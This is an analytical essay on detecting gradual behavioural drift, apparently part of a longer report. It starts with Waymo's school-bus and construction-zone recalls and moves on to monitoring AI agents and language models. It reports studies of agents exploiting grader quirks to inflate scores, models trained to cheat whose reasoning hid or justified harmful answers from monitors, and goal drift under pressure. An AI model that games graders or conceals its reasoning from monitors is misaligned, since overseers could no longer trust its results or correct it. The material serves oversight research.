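Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The number of illegal passes is a convenient process measure because the law defines the wrong decision, so nobody has to estimate how dangerous each pass was.

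Waymo explained what went wrong in a recall notice it filed with NHTSA in December 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path while the bus was still showing its signals.

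This was a sudden change in the cars' decisions, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone would detect a slow one. It does show that a decision can change when engineers alter a different part of the system. The feature for clearing the way was old, and a test of that feature alone might have found nothing wrong. Replaying recorded school-bus encounters through both the old and new releases would have been a better test. Waymo evaluates each version before release, but its checks evidently didn't catch this fault.

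The first known case came on September 22, when a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded in. The company found it through its own monitoring of cars on the road. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and drove around its front and down its left side while children were getting off. It is unclear from NHTSA's documents whether these were the same event. A local television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

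NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17 because of a media report on the Atlanta case. Its file listed one incident, no crashes and no injuries. After talking to Waymo and considering how many miles the fleet was driving, the agency thought there had very likely been other incidents.

Waymo's engineers found the fault the same month while analysing what the recall notice calls "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out. On October 30 the company decided to fix it without waiting for the next regular release. The new software reached the cars in stages between November 5 and November 17.

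Meanwhile, violations continued in Texas. In a letter to Waymo in late November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the remedy failed, because some cars didn't receive it until November 17.

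The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo declined. On November 24, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, and on December 10 the company filed it, covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, but no collisions.

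### Why the crash record was silent

Atlanta's schools had recorded six illegal passes by then, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), for a total of 25 in the two cities. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured someone, which is only a guess, those 25 would add 0.025 expected injury crashes. Between mid-September and November 17, the fleet would have had about 12 injury crashes of all kinds. No analysis of crash rates could have detected such a small increase. Waymo instead found the fault in its records of decisions and chose a fix about six weeks after the software reached most of the fleet.

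The absence of collisions is only slightly reassuring, because the danger could still be anywhere from trivial to very serious. Even if each pass had an 11 percent chance of ending in a collision, a run of 25 without one would happen about one time in 20.

People who favour outcome measures could reply that a decision can be illegal without making the roads measurably more dangerous, and the school-bus cases don't refute that. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and Waymo's board considered how often they do before deciding on the recall. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, claimed the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But neither his statement nor the recall notice gives the rate at which the cars or human drivers pass stopped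 buses.

### After the remedy

By mid-January 2026, Austin's count of violations had risen from 19 to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These five new violations don't show whether the remedy helped. If schools were open for about six of the eight weeks in between, the old pace of 1.5 a week would have produced about nine. But even if nothing had improved, there would be about a 12 percent chance of seeing five or fewer.

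One of the new cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

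In this case, a person was part of the decision process. A count of illegal passes includes that person's mistake, while a test of the software alone would miss it. But the count doesn't separate human errors from software faults, so somebody has to investigate each case.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. NHTSA has kept the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

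The majority of incidents falling after the remedy date shows that the cars kept passing buses illegally, but not that they did so more often. Suppose NHTSA counted incidents from mid-September 2025 to the end of May 2026, a period with about 9 weeks before the remedy date and about 25 school weeks after it. If the fleet drove 2 million miles a week before that date and 3 million a week after it, it covered 18 million miles before and 75 million after. Most of the incidents would then come after the remedy unless the rate per mile had fallen by at least 76 percent. A remedy that prevented two-thirds of the violations would still leave most of the incidents after that date.

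Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence of progress, since Austin had been quick to issue tickets before. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. For example, the first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on September 22, 2025, didn't lead to one.

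A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but that crash is part of a separate investigation. According to NHTSA (2026), the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV.

### Who was watching, and the missing count of buses

Several groups detected the violations independently. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, and television video prompted the federal investigation. Good Morning America reported that cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded the incidents there. These cameras are useful because they record a violation even if the Waymo fails to recognise the bus.

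However, bus cameras catch violations only where a district has installed them and someone checks the recordings, so Austin's high count may partly reflect good cameras and a determined school district. Publicity can also raise the number of reports, because more people look for violations. Stop-arm cameras photograph the vehicles that fail to stop, so they don't show how many Waymos stopped correctly.

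The measure that an analyst needs is

$$\text{share passed illegally} = \frac{\text{stopped school buses passed illegally}}{\text{stopped school buses met}}$$

On December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing number, which was how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident, which software version the car was running, and how the company checks that its cars obey the signals on buses. However, NHTSA requested only one total of encounters per vehicle, without dates or software versions. The answers would give the overall share of encounters that led to an incident, but they wouldn't show whether that share rose in September and fell in November.

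Without knowing how many buses the cars encountered, outsiders can't tell whether a rising count means worse decisions or more driving near schools. Waymo's reference to increased rates suggests that it had adjusted for this number, so the reference is better evidence of a real change than any count from a school district. But the recall notice doesn't include the rates or how Waymo calculated them.

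The cause of some cases is also uncertain. Atlanta's six violations go back to May, so any that came before the August release must have had another cause.

Waymo traced the school bus fault to a new way of predicting other road users, and no source shows that this change was part of its effort to make the cars more assertive. *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Joe Wilkins, 2025) described the fault and the assertive style side by side. The two do have something in common, since Waymo wanted its cars to stop holding up traffic, and the faulty software drove past buses to avoid holding them up. Waymo could test for a link by replaying the bus encounters with versions of the software that lack the assertive changes.

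### Construction zones on the freeway

In June 2026 Waymo filed another recall, covering 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which the cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On May 18, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said this happened because the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

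The company restricted freeway driving after each group of events. It started installing new software on June 16 and resuming freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every car by June 29.

The construction-zone cases may not involve drift. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, and Waymo doesn't blame any particular release. Waymo began freeway operations only in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The cars may have had the same weakness for years and started to encounter more freeway construction zones. That would be a change in the situation mix, and an analyst would need to know how many construction zones the cars had encountered to distinguish it from drift.

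The events also came in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on April 19, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on May 18. Treating the 13 events as independent would overestimate how much evidence they provide about the fleet, because one confusing closure can mislead every Waymo that reaches it. Counting closures instead of cars would avoid this.

The problem returned on November 5, 2026, when three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway (Josh Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press, 2026). On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then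 suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. It said the construction-zone incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for the article that reported the ban and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles had tripled the year before, but the company had also put more cars on the road. Some of the fall may come from a change in the reporting rules in June 2025, since companies no longer have to report many minor crashes.

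Even a real fall in the overall crash rate would be weak evidence of how the cars drive in construction zones. News coverage of the ban, such as Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, quoted Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers. But that comparison leaves out freeways, so it wouldn't have changed even if cars had crashed in the freeway construction zones.

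The DMV blocked Waymo's robotaxis from freeways without waiting for a crash rate. It acted because of the decisions the cars had made, and because similar incidents had happened in May and had recurred despite Waymo's corrections. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the freeways.

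## What software agents show about pass rates and process measures

Researchers who study software agents can give one version of an agent the same programming task a hundred times, do the same with another version, and log every step. This kind of comparison isn't possible for Waymo's software on the road, because nobody can rerun the autumn of 2025 with an older version and count the school buses it would have passed.

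A software *agent* is a language model with tools. It receives a task and issues commands one at a time, getting the result of each before issuing the next, until it stops. The logged steps are its *trajectory*. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that an automatic grader accepts, for example because a repaired program passes a set of tests. The pass rate should reveal small changes if any outcome measure can, because failures on hard tasks are far more common than crashes.

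### How much a pass rate varies by chance

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how far pass rates move when nothing has changed. They studied methods that try to improve an agent without retraining its language model. In each round, a program generates new instructions, notes or supporting code, the agent attempts some tasks with them, and the higher-scoring version is kept. The team completed 1,030 of these improvement runs and recorded more than 2.1 million test trajectories.

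They split the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

The first part, σ², is *evaluation noise*, the variation between repeated tests of one fixed agent. The second, τ², is *run-to-run variance*, the variation in true quality between agents that one method produces on separate occasions. An operator checking whether a particular agent has changed has to account only for σ², while an operator comparing two methods of updating agents has to account for both.

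On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, σ reached 4.5 percentage points. With that much noise, two tests of an unchanged agent will differ by more than 6 points about a third of the time. To detect a fall of 2 points reliably, an analyst would have to run each version on the whole test set about 80 times. On three other benchmarks, σ was between 1.0 and 3.7 points.

The improvement runs also produced something close to gradual drift, since the agents changed a little in each round. The recorded pass rates rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when Zeng and colleagues retested every version with eight attempts per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The recorded scores had risen because the selection step kept versions that were lucky in their one attempt at each task.

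A pass rate can also mislead because a pass only shows that the grader accepted the output. The researchers examined large reported gains on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90 percent of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the grader. On a spreadsheet benchmark, for instance, writing computed values instead of formulas raised the score by about 30 points. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The argument that outcomes are hard to fake is therefore much weaker for benchmark scores than for physical outcomes such as broken bones.

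### Whether the agent checks its work

Zeng and colleagues also tried a process measure, the share of check commands in a trajectory whose failure messages are not masked. A *check command* verifies the state of the work, for example by running a test after an edit. Its failure message is *masked* if the agent cannot tell from the output that something went wrong.

For an unmodified agent running on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the noise variance was 0.073 for pass or fail and 0.0013 for the process measure, a ratio of about 57. For agents modified by the seven improvement methods, the ratio was between 13 and 57. One likely reason is that a trajectory has only one pass-or-fail result but can contain many checks, and an average of many checks varies less than a single check.

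If both measures shifted by 2 percentage points, an analyst would need about 2,900 trajectories from each version to detect the shift in the pass rate, and about 50 to detect it in the share of unmasked checks.

That comparison depends heavily on the "if", because a harmful change need not move both measures equally. As with near misses, what matters is the noise and the size of the shift together:

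$$\text{gain in speed} = \frac{\text{noise variance of pass or fail}}{\text{noise variance of process measure}} \times \left(\frac{\text{shift in process measure}}{\text{shift in pass rate}}\right)^2$$

Suppose an update lowers the pass rate by 2 points but the share of unmasked checks by only 0.2 points. The process measure would then need about 5,100 trajectories to detect the change, more than the pass rate would. With a noise ratio of 57, the process measure detects a change faster only if it moves at least 13 percent as far as the pass rate. With a ratio of 13, it has to move at least 28 percent as far. A share that stayed at 95 percent whatever the agent did would have almost no noise, but it would be useless for detecting drift. The share might also miss an agent that began to misread its users' requests, because the agent could check the wrong work as carefully as before.

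In the experiment, two methods changed the share of file edits that the agent immediately follows with a test or other check. Trace2Skill raised this share by 8.73 points on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and AHE lowered it by 17.98 points on GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither change was visible in the pass rates of the same runs. The experiment didn't establish how far a different process measure, the share of unmasked checks, moves when an agent gets worse.

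The rise is weak evidence, at 2.17 standard errors, because a team that compares seven methods will fairly often get one result of that size by chance. The fall, at 4.19 standard errors, is much more convincing. A supporter of process measures would also want to know about it, since an agent that tests fewer of its edits has less protection against its own mistakes. But these results don't show that the fall did any harm, because the extra tests may rarely have caught anything on these tasks.

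Zeng and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and say that a process measure is a diagnostic, not a way to choose the better agent. An agent that passes more checks does not necessarily solve more tasks, and choosing versions by how many checks they pass would again turn a measure into a target.

### Drift within a single task

Research on programming agents often uses "drift" for something that happens within minutes. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, define behavioural drift as a condition in a trajectory that deviates from common expectations. Their agents repair reported bugs in large software projects, and the instructions set out a plan: find the bug, reproduce it, write a patch and validate the patch. A monitor called LivePlan applies fixed rules to each step and looks for ten types of drift:

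| Group | Types of drift | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | Patching before finding the bug; finishing without a patch; submitting without validation | Block the step and advise |
| Oscillation | Repeating the same reasoning; repeating the same actions | Block the step and advise |
| Long stagnation | Too many steps in a row spent on navigation, reproduction, patching or validation | Advise only |
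| Repeated action | Going back to an earlier action | Advise only |

By these rules, 86 percent of completed trajectories on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro contained at least one drift when agents worked without LivePlan's help, as did 78 percent on the easier SWE-bench Verified. The agents passed about half of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so at least 28 percent of the trajectories there both drifted and succeeded.

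A flag of this kind is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular attempt will fail. Liu and colleagues accept that some drifts are harmless, since an agent may need a long search to find a bug that spans several files. Their limit for stagnation is seven steps in the same phase. The longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps in successful attempts and 7.6 in failed ones, so close that the rule will flag some attempts that are going well. The more serious types of drift, which LivePlan blocks, appeared in 56 percent of trajectories on SWE-bench Pro and 40 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

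When LivePlan detects drift, a more capable language model can advise the agent on its next step. Across three agent models and two benchmarks, this advice raised pass rates by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points. The share of trajectories with serious drift fell to 34 percent on SWE-bench Pro and 14 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

This is better evidence of a link between process and outcome than the hospital statistics, because the researchers intervened in the process and the outcomes improved. However, the agents also received help from a more capable model, which might have raised pass rates even if the drifts themselves were harmless. Two simpler versions, which the team tested on SWE-bench Pro, help to separate these effects:

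| What the agent received | Rise in pass rate on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|
| Standard messages when the rules detected drift | 1.7 to 5.8 points |
| Advice from the more capable model every five steps, whether or not there was drift | 2.0 to 13.0 points |
| Advice when the rules detected drift (LivePlan) | 5.5 to 15.2 points |

Detecting drift seems to have helped, since advice worked better when the rules set its timing. But much of the improvement came from the quality of the advice.

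All of this is drift within tasks, not gradual drift, in which a decision process changes over months. An agent that skips validation in 30 percent of its tasks in both January and December often drifts within tasks, but its decision process has not drifted over the year. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses the same phrase, "behavioral drift", for unintended changes that follow a provider's unannounced updates. A reader who confuses the two meanings could take the 86 percent as a sign that agents are becoming less reliable.

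The two can still work together, because the share of tasks with each type of drift is a process measure that an operator can track from version to version. This share can vary widely between models. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan found plan violations in 81 percent of tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 2 percent with MiniMax-M2.5. Fixed rules also suit long comparisons, since they give the same result for the same trajectory every time. A language model used as a judge adds noise, and its provider may update it during the comparison.

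### Keeping to a goal over a long run

Some runs fall between a single bug repair and a year of updates in length, with one agent working towards one goal for thousands of steps. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions as the run continues. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language-model agents, measured goal drift against a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The agents either faced competing goals or first had to pursue another goal as a means to the original one.

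All the agents tended to drift more in settings that required them to adapt over a long time and put them under adversarial pressure. The experiments also gave evidence of a mechanism for this drift, in which agents become more likely to continue the patterns in their record of earlier steps as that record grows. Goal drift would then reinforce itself, because each departure from the goal becomes part of the pattern.

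Newer models are better at keeping to a goal under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a simulated stock market, where they were told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models largely kept to that goal. But when the researchers started them with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it.

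A test therefore has to include the agent's history. An operator might replace an old model with a better one and let it carry on from the existing record. A test of the new model from a blank start would show no drift, while the working agent continued in the old model's direction. The *frozen twin* described earlier, a copy of the system as it was at approval, could reveal the difference if it and the working agent received the same tasks. The experiment took place in a simulation, so it doesn't show how often operators hand over a record that has already gone wrong.

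### Models that change under the same name

Many operators rent the language model inside their agent from a company that can change it at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models this way. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one described in the safety documents. Two of the nine published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has been in use since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. As with Waymo's single software label, a constant name is weak evidence that the system hasn't changed.

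*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) suggests how large such a change can be. It graded negative behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, in simulated conversations with users who showed signs of delusional thinking. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour when accessed through OpenAI's API. In October, under the same name, it showed more positive than negative behaviour, by a similar factor.

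The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so a difference in testing might explain part of the reversal. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, which makes a real change in ChatGPT-5 more likely. With only 14 opening prompts and two dates, the comparison can't show whether the change happened overnight or over several weeks.

Continuous tracking can answer that kind of question. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies offer models, every hour for more than four months. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some endpoints report the highest of these. The team sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They then compared the averages from two adjacent periods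 of 24 readings:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{now}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}\right|$$

Here ā is the average log probability of token i, and n is the number of different tokens recorded. This measures P(action | situation) almost directly, whereas most monitors have to estimate it by counting choices.

In tests on altered copies of five open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Overall, it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for a monitor based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The uncertainty ranges of those two figures overlap, but hourly monitoring would cost an estimated $0.14 a year with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

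The team identified 37 suspected changes on the live endpoints, including 34 in models with public weights. No company confirmed any of the changes. Two of the companies they contacted didn't reply, and two declined to share details.

This is an extreme process measure. It is highly sensitive, but its results reveal very little about what changed. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an alarm caused by retraining from one caused by new hardware. It also can't show whether the model now makes worse decisions. They recommend it as a cheap first alarm that prompts fuller tests.

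As used on live endpoints, the method would be poor at detecting slow drift because it compared each day's readings with those from the day before. Keeping the first month's readings as a fixed reference would require almost no extra resources, though the threshold would have to allow for harmless hardware changes.

More meaningful tests have to allow for models that give different answers to the same question. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. They also checked how often a version disagreed with itself, and the figures were 2.8 and 7.0 percent. The statistic in *RADE*, the share of requests on which two versions choose differently, could therefore be well above zero for an unchanged model.

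Kaplan recommends starting with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference beyond chance, then retraining copies of the model with known amounts of harmful material to learn how small a change the test can detect. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly but the overall score didn't change. The other five diluted the shift, just as counting all of a fleet's crashes together can hide a change in left turns.

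### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can log it along with the actions. The reasoning can help distinguish decisions that look identical in the action log. Suppose two agents both submit a patch without testing it. If one wrote that the patch only corrects a comment and the other wrote that the tests take too long, only the second is a reason for concern. Reasoning also comes before the action, so LivePlan can detect that an agent is repeating the same thoughts before the agent takes its next step.

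A model's reasoning can reveal a problem that its final answers don't. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat in its training tasks. In 40 to 80 percent of its misaligned responses, harmful reasoning came before an acceptable final answer, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed those cases.

The value of reasoning as a process measure depends on whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it states the considerations that actually determined the decision. Chua and colleagues (2025) retrained a model on subtly harmful medical advice and found that the reasoning before its bad answers often read like a harmless justification, and that a monitor reading it often missed the problem.

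Kaplan's own experiment shows a different weakness. He retrained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With up to three-quarters harmful advice, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. They changed clearly only at 90 percent. Yet measurements of the model's internal state changed steadily as the harmful share grew, and so did its answers when he asked again with the reasoning switched off.

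The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so an operator who monitored both would have seen no drift. The reasoning could still be faithful, since it may have corrected the model's altered tendencies, which is roughly how Kaplan interprets the result. But replacing the reasoning with meaningless text appeared to hide about half as much of the drift as real reasoning did. If that estimate holds up, the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the model's decisions.

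Signs of trouble in an agent's reasoning are therefore a good reason to investigate, but reassuring reasoning is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The experiments used models that researchers had deliberately altered, so they don't show how often an ordinary agent's reasoning is misleading.

Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off, because operators often shorten it or switch it off to save time and money. If a model has drifted for months while its reasoning kept the change out of its answers, shortening or switching off the reasoning could make the whole change appear in a day. The operator would see a sudden failure and might blame that adjustment instead of the months of retraining before it.
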